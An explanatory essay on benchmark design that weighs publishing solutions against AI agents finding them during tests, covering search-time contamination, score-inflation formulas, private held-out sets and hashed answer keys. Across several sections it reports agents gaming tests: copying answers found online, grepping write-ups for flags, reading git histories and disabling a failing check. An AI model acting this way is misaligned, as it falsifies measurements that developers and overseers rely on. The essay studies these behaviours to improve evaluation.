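# Should benchmark creators publish solutions when AI agents search for them?

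## What a benchmark publishes and how an agent can reach its answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its creators must decide how much of it to put online. For years, the main worry was that published answers would end up in a model's training data. Many AI systems now search the web and run commands during the test, so they can also find published answers while working on a question.

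One task in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants, is to report the volume of a fish bag in cubic metres, as calculated in the University of Leicester paper "Can Hiccup Supply Enough Fish to Maintain a ..."

A benchmark's creators can release the question, the answer key, a reference solution, the grader and transcripts of past attempts. The answer key lists the correct answers used to score responses, and for this task it holds one number. A reference solution also shows how to reach the answer. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) had each question's writer record the steps they took, the tools they used and the time they needed. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a response is correct. GAIA's grader is a program that checks for a near-exact match with the key, after some normalising for the type of answer. A transcript records a system's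 reasoning, tool calls and results during one run, and it often contains the answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, and released the logs of all 21,730 runs.

Creators can decide separately whether to publish each of these. Mialon and colleagues released all 466 questions and the scoring program, but published the answers and annotations for only 166 questions. They withheld them for the other 300, which are used to score systems on a public leaderboard. The fish-bag question is one of the 166 with published answers.

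Coding benchmarks have similar parts. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task in Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, consists of an instruction, a packaged software environment, a suite of tests and an "oracle" solution. The tests replace an answer key, since many different programs could be correct. The solution is included partly for quality control. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task, because a known working output that passes every grader proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work. However, an agent that finds this solution can copy it to pass the tests.

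### Why cleaning the training data does not help

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as web search, a browser or a command line. It can have seen the answers in two different ways.

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. A developer can try to prevent this by finding the benchmark's files and deleting them before training. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves questions or answers during a test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for cases where retrieved material gives clues to an answer because it derives from the test set.

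Removing every trace of GAIA from a model's training data does not stop an agent from finding a copy of it online during the test. Suppose the training data contained nothing about the fish bag, and the agent searches the web for the title of the Leicester paper. The search engine returns a list of links with short extracts. The agent opens one, which adds the page's text to the text the model is working from. If the page is a copy of GAIA, it contains both the question and the answer, so the model only has to repeat the number.

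An agent can look up a benchmark's answers even if its model never saw them in training. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, points out that this can happen when a benchmark is newer than the model, so the model could not have trained on its questions.

Until recently, agents searching for published answers were a side issue, as GAIA's design shows. Mialon and colleagues relied on the answers not appearing in plain text on the internet, which was a sensible defence against memorisation. That defence no longer held for 166 questions once their answers went online as part of GAIA.

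Agents sometimes use answers they find online instead of relying on their own reasoning. Han and colleagues describe a run in which Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, then found the official one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that instead. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research abandoning its line of reasoning on a medical question after opening a page with the answer on Chegg, a study-help site.

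For many tasks, benchmark creators can't simply cut off web access, because search is the skill being tested. GAIA's creators wanted an agent to find the Leicester paper and read the volume from it, but an agent could instead copy the same number from a page of GAIA answers. GAIA grades only the response, so the agent gets full marks either way, and the only way to tell which source it used is to check the transcript.

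### Three routes to an answer

The creator may have posted the copy that the agent finds, as happened with the fish bag question. A team that used GAIA's public questions to track its progress reported on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers host datasets and models, that Microsoft's Bing had indexed the official GAIA page. A search for the Leicester paper's title returned an extract containing both the question and the answer, so an agent could have read the answer without opening the page. GAIA's maintainers apologised and put the files behind a gate. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page now requires users to agree not to reshare the data outside a gated or private repository. Creators can close this route themselves, but a gate doesn't remove copies that people or crawlers made before it went up.

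Copies that other people post are harder to deal with. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, was already gated when Han and colleagues found open copies with answers that other users had uploaded. One third party gates its mirror of GAIA on Hugging Face and warns that crawlable answers are how the benchmark "stops measuring anything", but a single careless uploader can still expose the answers. Answers also appear in research papers. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents finding the official answers to tasks from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web errands, on Hugging Face and on the preprint server arXiv.

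Some benchmarks use problems whose solutions other people had published before the benchmark existed. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which contestants have to extract a secret string called a flag and often post write-ups afterwards. CAISI's logs show OpenAI's GPT-5 downloading such write-ups, searching them for text in the format of a flag, and submitting the match. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, which the maintainers have since fixed. OpenAI's o3 fetched the current version of the code it was supposed to repair. The agents would have found this material even if the benchmarks' creators had kept all their own files private, so the decision about publishing solutions matters much less for benchmarks of this sort than it first appears.

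The last route needs no internet access, because the answer is already inside the test environment. A SWE-bench Verified task gives the agent a working copy of a software project, including its git history, the log of every change to the code. In some tasks the log continued past the date of the bug, and NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study reports that users found agents reading about later changes to the project there. CAISI also found that a configuration file in its own set-up for a Cybench task contained the solution string, and that agents had come across it. At Anthropic, Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history left from its own previous trials, although each trial should have started from a clean environment.

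Whoever builds or runs the environment is responsible for cleaning it up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing git histories, configuration files and anything else that reveals a solution. This is still necessary when the answer key is secret or web access is blocked.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the CAISI study in November 2025, distinguish "solution contamination", where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Grader gaming is related to the three routes above but separate from them, because it takes no leaked answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, disabled a failing check in some code instead of fixing the bug behind it. Hamin and Edelman judge both by whether the model subverted the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether it broke an explicit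 rule, so an agent that copies answers from Hugging Face ruins the measurement even if nobody told it to stay off the site.

### How much a found answer adds to a score

Score inflation is the part of a score that comes from finding answers rather than from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It depends on three numbers. Let f be the share of tasks whose answer the agent finds, p1 its accuracy on those tasks with the answer in hand, and p0 the accuracy it would have had on the same tasks without it. Write q for its accuracy on all the other tasks. Then:

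measured score = (1 − f) × q + f × p1

score without the leak = (1 − f) × q + f × p0

score inflation = f × (p1 − p0)

The q terms cancel, so performance on the unaffected tasks drops out.

In an invented example, an agent takes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks and finds the answers to 50 of them, so f is 5%. Without the answers, it would have got 40% of those 50 right, or 20 tasks. With them, it gets 95% right, or 47.5 tasks on average. The gain of 27.5 tasks in 1,000 raises its score by 0.05 × (95 − 40) = 2.75 percentage points.

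The gain is less than 5 points because the agent would have solved some of the leaked tasks anyway. The same leak adds 0.25 points on an easy benchmark, with p0 at 90%, and 4.25 points on a hard one, with p0 at 10%. So the same rate of leakage inflates scores most on hard benchmarks, which people use to tell the best systems apart.

A gain of a couple of points can reorder a ranking if agents differ in how often they find answers. Suppose the agent above has a true score of 60% and a rival that never opens the leaked pages has 62%. The published scores will be 62.75% and 62%, so the weaker agent will rank higher. Hamin and Edelman also object that loopholes unfairly penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions.

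Wang and colleagues separate search results that only point to benchmark material, pages that contain the question or its source passage without the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only the last kind clearly belongs in f; the other two did not reliably raise accuracy in their data. The value of p1 is not always close to 100%, since some websites list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order, which at first misled the agent that Wang and colleagues studied.

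The hard one is p0, because it describes something that did not happen. The tempting shortcut is to use accuracy on tasks where the agent found nothing, but those may be easier or harder tasks. If agents go hunting for the benchmark mostly when they are stuck, the leaked tasks will be the harder ones and the comparison will understate the inflation. Han and colleagues did better on this point. They took the questions where an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face copy, blocked Hugging Face, and ran the same questions again. This is still an estimate. If a second copy survives on some other site, the measured p0 is too high and the inflation looks too small, whereas a block that also removes honest sources has the opposite effect. (Measured rates vary a good deal between benchmarks and agents.)

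### The creator's dilemma

Creators have a reason to publish files that help an agent cheat, because outsiders often need the same files to check the result. Wang and colleagues, who document the leaks at length, also credit public benchmarks with making evaluation transparent and reproducible. When CAISI used language models to search transcripts for cheating, the models became more reliable once they had the intended solutions to compare against. CAISI therefore encourages benchmark developers to distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format, but suggests they consider doing so only on request, in case the files end up in training data or in an agent's search results.

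Publishing transcripts poses the same difficulty. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs of the runs behind its leaderboard, so when the git-history loophole was discovered, outsiders could check how far it had affected the results. But Han and colleagues warn that sharing an agent's search logs can spread benchmark data beyond its original source. They still released their own complete logs so that others could audit the findings.

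Creators and evaluators take four broad approaches. The first is to publish everything, including solutions, on the view that open scrutiny matters more than the effect of copying on scores. The second is to keep the answers private, in a held-out set that the creator uses only for scoring. The third is to publish with safeguards such as encryption, gated downloads or canary strings (unique markers that help developers filter the files out of training data). The fourth is to publish and control the run, by cutting the agent's internet access or blocking certain addresses, and then to check the transcripts for anything that got through. Many benchmarks combine these approaches. GAIA's 166 public answers are behind a gated download, and its other 300 are private.

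## The case for publishing solutions in full

The Chinese company Tencent made one of the most complete benchmark releases of 2026. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes a suite of coding, web-design, office and security tasks. The suite's creators put all the task files, software environments, grading tests and reference solutions online so that "any third party can re-run each task and inspect its content". They contrast their suite with CursorBench, which the maker of the Cursor coding tool builds from its users' real sessions and keeps closed. Outsiders can't see its tasks, so they can't rule out that the selection favours the vendor's own agent.

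Others want openness as a general rule. In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks and wrote that, as a basic requirement for release, a benchmark "must be open-sourced". *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) calls for "complete transparency as the community standard". It found two Arabic benchmarks, each with about 10,000 items, whose creators had published results but neither the data nor the code, so other researchers cannot verify the results.

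The largest machine-learning conferences can enforce such a rule. The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers on evaluations and datasets requires authors to make new datasets and benchmark code available to reviewers at submission, without a personal request. The organisers may reject noncompliant papers without review, and authors must make everything public by the deadline for the final version. The conference allows access controls only as an exception, for instance for sensitive medical data. According to the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ, authors may not limit access for other reasons, so restricting it only to keep answers away from search engines would be hard to justify.

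Even these advocates accept some secrecy. NeurIPS lets authors keep a private held-out set to avoid contamination, as long as the public portion is the paper's main contribution. The Arabic survey also accepts test sets with hidden answers. So the case for publishing *every* solution must rest on what people can do with the full set but not with part of it.

### What outsiders can do with the files

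Publishing the grader's code lets outsiders check whether it measures what it should. CyberGym asks agents to write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers a known security flaw. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* page, which documents a public version of the test, records that in April 2026 its maintainers fixed a bug that had made the grader test the wrong proof of concept. They declared all earlier results invalid. Anyone who had used the old version could see what had changed and which of their results to discard.

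A grader can also be biased without having a bug. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 blog post by Bansal and Maini, looks at companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. The post simulates two such companies, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of their human experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two trained models' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred the one trained on its answers 61% of the time. The result depended on the grader even though neither simulated company had cheated or leaked any questions. The size of the bias may differ among human experts, but a reader who knows only the final ranking cannot check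 for it.

Publishing the answer key lets outsiders challenge individual answers, and corrections can change a comparison between models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equally many errors on a set of school maths problems, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude once researchers had cleaned up the set. A worked solution helps further. An outsider who gets 14 when the key has 12 can't tell from the numbers alone who is right, but can use a full derivation to find the step on which they disagree.

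Publishing solutions also gives small laboratories the same access as large ones. When solutions are kept secret, someone often still has access to them. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that its creators kept mostly private. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and it came out only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Competitors had no such access. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't.

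*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a similar imbalance on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on which of two models gave the better response. One company tested 27 private variants before releasing a model, and the two companies that received the most data each got about a fifth of it. The Arena has no answer key, so this is evidence about unequal access in general. Publishing a benchmark's key would not stop a company from trying 27 variants and reporting the best one, but it would let a university group do the same.

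Finally, researchers can build on published solutions. Wang, Schiller and colleagues, in *ExploitGym* (2026), built a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. For many of the Linux kernel tasks, they started from complete attacks that other researchers had published with write-ups, and cut each one down to an input that only triggers the flaw. For the V8 browser engine, Google's automatically generated test cases were private, so the team had to recover inputs from the tests that programmers had attached to each repair. Hundreds of tasks came from the earlier CyberGym collection, which includes a triggering input and the fix for each flaw. Students can also use published solutions to learn how an expert would do the task.

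### What each purpose requires

These benefits don't all depend on the same files. The table shows what each one needs and how much of that benefit would remain if a benchmark's creators published the questions and the grader's code but withheld the answer key and solutions.

| Purpose | What it needs | With the key and solutions private |
|---|---|---|
| Compare systems | A scoring service that treats entrants alike | Survives, for anyone the service accepts |
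| Rescore saved responses | The responses, the grader and the key | Only the creators can do it |
| Rerun the whole test | All of that, plus the questions, prompts, settings and environment | Outsiders can repeat the run, but the creators must score it |
| Find wrong answers | The questions and the key, with worked solutions to settle disputes | Outsiders can spot unclear questions but few wrong answers |
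| Diagnose failures | Transcripts and worked solutions | Outsiders see what the agent did, but have no correct route to compare it with |
| Detect copying | Transcripts and the key | Only the creators and auditors they trust can do it reliably |
| Teach, or build new benchmarks | Worked solutions | Lost, unless the creators release some examples |

Most readers want benchmarks for comparing AI systems, the use that requires the least openness. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announces a system for collecting scores in public, where anyone can submit a result for any model and a shared file specifies how to run each test. One of the first benchmarks on it was Humanity's Last Exam, whose files are gated, so a public record of scores can work without freely downloadable answers. The company says the system exposes who tested what, when and how, but concedes that it won't stop developers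 from training on test sets.

Rerunning a test requires much more than the answer key, and creators often leave out the other parts. An agent's score depends on its prompt, on settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and on the harness, the software that gives the agent its tasks and tools. Cao and colleagues found that 38% of code benchmarks lacked essential information such as prompts, and that only half gave the model settings. Just 6% provided the environment used in the creators' experiments. About 15% were unavailable, in some cases because links no longer worked.

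Agent benchmarks have the same problem. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark, and none fully specified its harness. The main reason was that creators identified their software environments by a repository name, and the repository's owner can change what that name points to. A fingerprint computed from the environment's contents would have fixed the exact version. The audit is a small pilot and presents its scoring scheme as tentative. Still, a team that publishes every answer can't make its score repeatable if it lets the environment change. Freezing the environment isn't enough for a benchmark that uses the live web, because search results change from week to week.

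A sample of solutions largely serves several of the other purposes. Newcomers can use it to learn the format and test their own set-up. If the creators choose the sample at random, outsiders can also use it to estimate how many errors the private part contains. If they check 100 published answers and find 4 wrong, a private set of 300 from the same source probably has around 12 wrong answers, give or take several. But outsiders can't correct those answers because they can't tell which ones are wrong.

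Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, suggest publishing a benchmark's design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, but keeping its content private. That content includes the questions as well as the answer key and the rule for matching responses to it. Outsiders could then debate whether the benchmark tests the right skill, but they could not check it for wrong answers or unfair questions, and such checks are a large part of what advocates of openness want.

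Creators can also delay publication. Cruz and Aji propose an "Olympiad" in which organisers keep the tasks secret until every entrant has submitted a fixed system, run all the systems in the same harness, and then release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness. Nearly everything in the table becomes possible after the event, but the organisers need new tasks for the next one.

### The objection that public answers reward searching

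The obvious objection is that publishing solutions can inflate scores. Wang and colleagues estimate this inflation at up to 4% for one agent on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They conclude that benchmark creators should control access, for example with private test sets.

Tencent's team tried to address part of this objection when writing the tasks. Of their 80 coding tasks, 34 derive from real changes to open-source software. The team rewrote each of these as a short, casual request from a colleague, so that searching for its wording would not lead to the original discussion of the change. But the full release puts the new wording online next to its solution, so an agent with web access could search for the request and find the benchmark itself, as agents could with GAIA's fish bag question. The team concedes that models may have seen the original code, or may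 train on the released tasks later, and plans to replace the tasks periodically.

The better reply is to blame how the evaluator ran the test, since an answer on a website only helps an agent that can reach the website. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the grading files enter the sandbox only after the agent has finished. The tests are "hidden" in the sense that the agent can't see them while it works, though the public can read them at any time. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests programming in obscure languages, also makes its test cases public but keeps them out of the model's prompt. Evaluators can go further by blocking websites or cutting off the internet.

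This reply moves the responsibility from the people who write benchmarks to the people who run them. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) makes a similar case about training data. It argues that nobody can interpret a score correctly without knowing how much of the test a model trained on, and asks developers to report it. By the same reasoning, developers could report how often an agent opened a page with the answers.

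Defenders of openness can also argue that copying is itself a useful test result. Someone who hires an agent to work out an answer would want to know whether it will look for someone else's and present it as its own. A benchmark can't test for this if the agent has no way to find any of the solutions.

*ExploitGym* shows how a benchmark might report such behaviour. An agent proves that its attack works by retrieving a flag, as in Cybench. A second agent then reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw or took a shortcut, such as using an easier flaw or a known public attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. The judging looks reliable, since one judge agreed with human experts on all 58 transcripts they had labelled and the other agreed on 56.

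In most of these shortcuts, the agents found another flaw by themselves, which takes considerable skill, rather than copying an answer. The gap between the two figures therefore measures how often they didn't use the assigned method. The judges also managed without a known working attack for every task, which weakens the claim that auditors always need a full set of solutions. Auditors do need the answer key for question-answering benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, for example, detected leaks by having a language model check whether each page an agent had opened supported the official answer.

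The reply fails when readers see only a final score. Claude Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 tasks when only flags are counted, which makes the two look nearly equal, but it leads by 37 when judged successes are counted. A leaderboard with a single column would show only one of these figures, and readers couldn't work out the other. If the benchmark's answers were public, they couldn't tell whether a model had solved the tasks carefully or was just good at finding the answers.

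Creators who publish everything also can't make others run the test properly. Anyone can download the files, run an agent with web access and announce its score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that developers frequently use non-standard prompts for the scores they report, and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. A warning in the benchmark's documentation won't appear in a press release that announces the score.

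Even a count of copied answers doesn't measure willingness to copy, because agents come across different numbers of answers. Suppose one agent opens 50 pages with answers and copies from 25 of them, while another opens 10 and copies from all 10. The second is more willing to copy, even though the first copied more often. Readers need the transcripts to make this comparison, because only the transcripts record how many answers each agent saw and what it did next. Of the 672 code benchmarks that Cao and colleagues surveyed, 17% had published their logs.

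## The case for keeping the answers private

An agent can't copy an answer key that isn't online, no matter how carelessly someone runs the test. Secrecy also guards against training contamination, because developers can't train on answers they don't have. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, cites both contamination of training data and "benchmark hacking" as reasons for keeping part of Humanity's Last Exam private.

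### What creators hold back

Creators can hide the answers alone, or the questions as well. The table shows how four benchmarks divide their tasks.

| Benchmark | Questions and answers public | Only the answers private | Questions and answers private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | About 300 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | None | A separate set |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | None | 276 from companies' own code, 858 from open-source code |
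| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | None | 120 "semi-private", 120 private |

GAIA entrants run their agents on the test questions and upload a file with one answer per question to a scoring server, which compares the file with a hidden key and calculates the percentage correct. Including the agent's reasoning is optional, according to the *GAIA Leaderboard* page. Entrants also need permission to submit. In *Request Submission Permission*, lliangchen quotes a server message refusing an unauthorised account and asks the maintainers for access.

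GAIA's maintainers used to rank agents on its public questions too, but closed that leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, still ranks agents on those 165 questions, and GAIA's hidden answer key does not protect these independently run scores.

GAIA's test questions are public, so anyone can work out an answer and post it. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prevent this by keeping some questions private along with their answers. They use the private set to check for overfitting, which here means that a model does better on the public questions than its ability warrants.

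SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer coding tasks, has two private parts. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, one part has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. A web search shouldn't find the solutions to these tasks, and Scale reports scores on them. Scale reserves the other part, 858 tasks from open-source projects, for its own analysis and doesn't publish the results. An agent that recognises one of these projects could still find the real fix online. Scale chose projects with restrictive "copyleft" licences to discourage developers from training on the code, but the licences don't stop an agent from looking up the fix.

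The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets visual puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, uses several levels of secrecy. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of its test, anyone can download the public puzzles. The foundation uses the semi-private ones to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts that the companies' servers will receive them. It saves the fully private puzzles for a competition in which the organisers run entrants' code offline, so those puzzles remain usable even if the semi-private ones leak.

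### Comparing public and private scores

A private set also helps to measure how much leaked answers have inflated the public score. The difficulty with the formula for score inflation was p0, the accuracy an agent would have had on the leaked tasks without the leak. A private set avoids the need to estimate it. If nobody has leaked the private tasks, the agent's score on them shows roughly what it would have scored on the public set without help. The difference between the two scores has three parts:

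public score − private score = score inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance matters because each set is only a sample of the tasks that the creators could have written. An agent may happen to do well on one sample and badly on another. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an agent that gets a share p of n tasks right, it is approximately:

standard error of a score = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

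standard error of the gap = √(public standard error² + private standard error²)

Suppose an agent scores 70% on 500 public tasks and 62% on 100 private ones. The standard errors are 2.0 points for the public score, 4.9 for the private score and 5.3 for the gap between them. The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the agent were equally good at both sets, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the agent is better at the public tasks.

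With 500 private tasks and the same scores, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.0 points. The gap is then about 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. Adding public tasks instead would barely help. With 100 private tasks and 10,000 public ones, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors.

Smaller amounts of inflation are much harder to detect. In the earlier invented example, leaked answers added 2.75 points to an agent's score. If its true score was about 57%, the creators would need roughly 2,600 tasks in each set for the gap to reach two standard errors. Few agent benchmarks are that large, so a public score that matches the private one doesn't rule out a few points of inflation. Averaging several runs of the agent reduces the randomness from individual runs, but one set may still have easier tasks by chance.

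The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The simplest way to arrange this is to write all the tasks first, then assign them to the sets at random. If the creators write the private tasks later or take them from a different source, the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

SWE-bench Pro shows how much this matters. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, read Scale's public and private leaderboards in September 2026. The table gives the four models that Scale ran with the same harness on both sets. The last column is derived from the leaderboards' margins of error.

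| Model | Public score | Private score | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Three of these four gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the private tasks come from start-ups' products and the public ones from open-source projects, and Scale Labs describes the private set as harder. The gaps could therefore be due to the difference in difficulty, leaked answers or both.

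The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.8, whereas one might expect all four models to lose similar amounts if scores fell only because the private tasks were harder. GPT-5.4 may have had more help from public solutions, or it may be worse at the kind of code that start-ups write. The gap between the two losses is weak evidence for either explanation, because it is only about two standard errors and compares the largest and smallest of the four losses.

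Faulty tasks can also create a gap between public and private scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% were broken. Some tests, for example, required details that the instructions didn't mention. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the private tasks, which could have a different share of faults. An agent that solves every sound task and fails every broken one would score 70% on a set with 30% broken tasks and 60% on a set with 40%, a 10-point gap without any copying.

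The comparison can also miss inflation. If the creators leave the git history in both sets of coding tasks, agents can read the fixes in both, and the two scores rise together. A gap also doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers from training or the agent found them during the test. For tasks that don't need the web, an evaluator can run both sets with and without web access. If the gap appears only with access, search is the likely cause.

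### Secrecy with an end date

Creators can still get most of the benefits of openness by releasing the answers once scoring no longer depends on them, as in the Olympiad that Cruz and Aji propose.

Benchmark creators need not keep the answers private for long. According to OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A benchmark that agents master this quickly is of little use for ranking the best systems after a year or so, and releasing its answers then would do little harm. But while the answers are private, a wrong one can distort a year of published scores before any outsider can notice it.

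Creators who retire a set also need to compare scores on it with scores on its replacement. They can do this by running the same agents on both sets while both are still secret. If those agents average 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, a score of 52% on the new set represents roughly the same ability as 60% did on the old. Once the old answers are public, creators can no longer make this comparison with new agents that can search.

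First Proof, a test of whether AI can do research mathematics, kept its answers secret for only about a week. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research whose proofs they hadn't published. They put encrypted answers online and made them readable after the deadline. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one with full web access. Afterwards everyone could compare the AI's proofs with the mathematicians' own, but the questions could no longer be used for the same kind of test.

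Another approach is to ask about very recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes 335 questions for search agents, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the creators built the set. The question writers started from recent entries in six sources, including earthquake records, sports results and newly disclosed software flaws. The creators left out widely reported events because models might learn about them from later updates. Reviewers then looked for older pages with the same information and rejected a question if those pages could replace all its recent evidence.

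*LiveBrowseComp* compares its questions with BrowseComp, an older set of 1,266 questions that also require long searches. Without search tools, one model answered 44.5% of a BrowseComp sample correctly in at least one of four attempts, but no model reached 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, eleven models scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp and between 28% and 43% on LiveBrowseComp. Each model scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp.

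To check that the new questions weren't simply harder, the creators gave both sets to people who hadn't written any of them and required at least two hours of searching before giving up on a question. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Scale's leaderboard page has no such comparison, so the drop on *LiveBrowseComp* is easier to interpret than the one on SWE-bench Pro. But the drop on *LiveBrowseComp* still doesn't measure copying. The creators attribute it mainly to general knowledge, since a model can often guess the answer to an older question and use the web only to confirm it.

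New questions also protect a benchmark only temporarily. The creators put the dataset on Hugging Face, and their paper includes the answers to some sample questions. An agent that takes the test later can search for the benchmark itself, as agents did with GAIA. The 90-day rule keeps the answers out of a model's memory for a while, but it doesn't keep them out of search results after publication. To prevent agents from looking up the answers, the creators would have to keep the answer key private or replace the questions regularly.

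### Proving that the answers did not change

The owner of an answer key could alter it while it is secret. For instance, a company that ranks AI models could change a few disputed answers after seeing which models those answers favour. A benchmark creator can rule this out by publishing a hash of the key before anyone takes the test.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file's contents can be guessed.

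The creator computes a hash of the answer key and posts the hash somewhere public and dated, where nobody can quietly edit it. Entrants then take the test. When the creator releases the key, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the posted one. If they match, the key hasn't changed since the hash was posted.

Short answers need an extra precaution if the creator publishes a separate hash for each one. Suppose an answer is a volume below 10 cubic metres, given to four decimal places. An agent with a command line could hash all 100,000 possibilities in under a second and see which one matches. The creator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each answer before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the answers are released. The agent would then have to guess the string as well, which isn't feasible.

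First Proof's encrypted answers serve a similar purpose, but anyone who obtains the key can read them early. A hash can't leak the answers this way because it doesn't contain them, but if the creators lose the original file, nobody can recover the answers from the hash.

Neither method shows that the answers are right, or that nobody saw them before the test. Creators could also publish hashes of several versions of the key and later reveal only the most convenient one, so each set should have a single official hash. If the creators find a mistake, they can release both the original key and a corrected version. Readers can then check the original against the hash and see how each correction changed the scores.

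### Exposure, repeated submissions and cost

To test a leading model, an evaluator usually has to send even private questions to its developer, because most of these models run on their developers' own servers. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it could save the questions and pay experts to solve them. The questions for Humanity's Last Exam were exposed this way before the exam existed, because Phan and colleagues had contributors try them on leading models before submitting them. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts.

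Test questions stored in a company's private logs are a bigger problem for training contamination than for search, because the logs don't show up in search engines and an agent still can't look up the answers. Evaluators can ask developers to agree not to keep or train on test questions, though they usually can't verify that developers comply.

The ARC Prize Foundation's offline competition avoids the problem, but only for entrants willing to hand over their systems. Google DeepMind is trying a method that might suit commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that uses cryptographically secure environments. Such environments are generally designed to test a model on a protected computer without showing the developer the questions or giving the evaluator the model.

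Scoring servers have a different weakness because each score reveals something about the answer key. The *GAIA Leaderboard* page gives scores to a hundredth of a percentage point, and each of its roughly 300 test questions is worth about a third of a point. An entrant could therefore change one answer at a time and keep each change that raised the score. This would take hundreds of submissions, so a limit on submissions largely prevents it.

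Entrants can also inflate a score without trying to learn any answers. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of an agent, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of the 20 will score about 75% on average, and the team can report that figure even though no version is better than the others. In practice, versions of one agent tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

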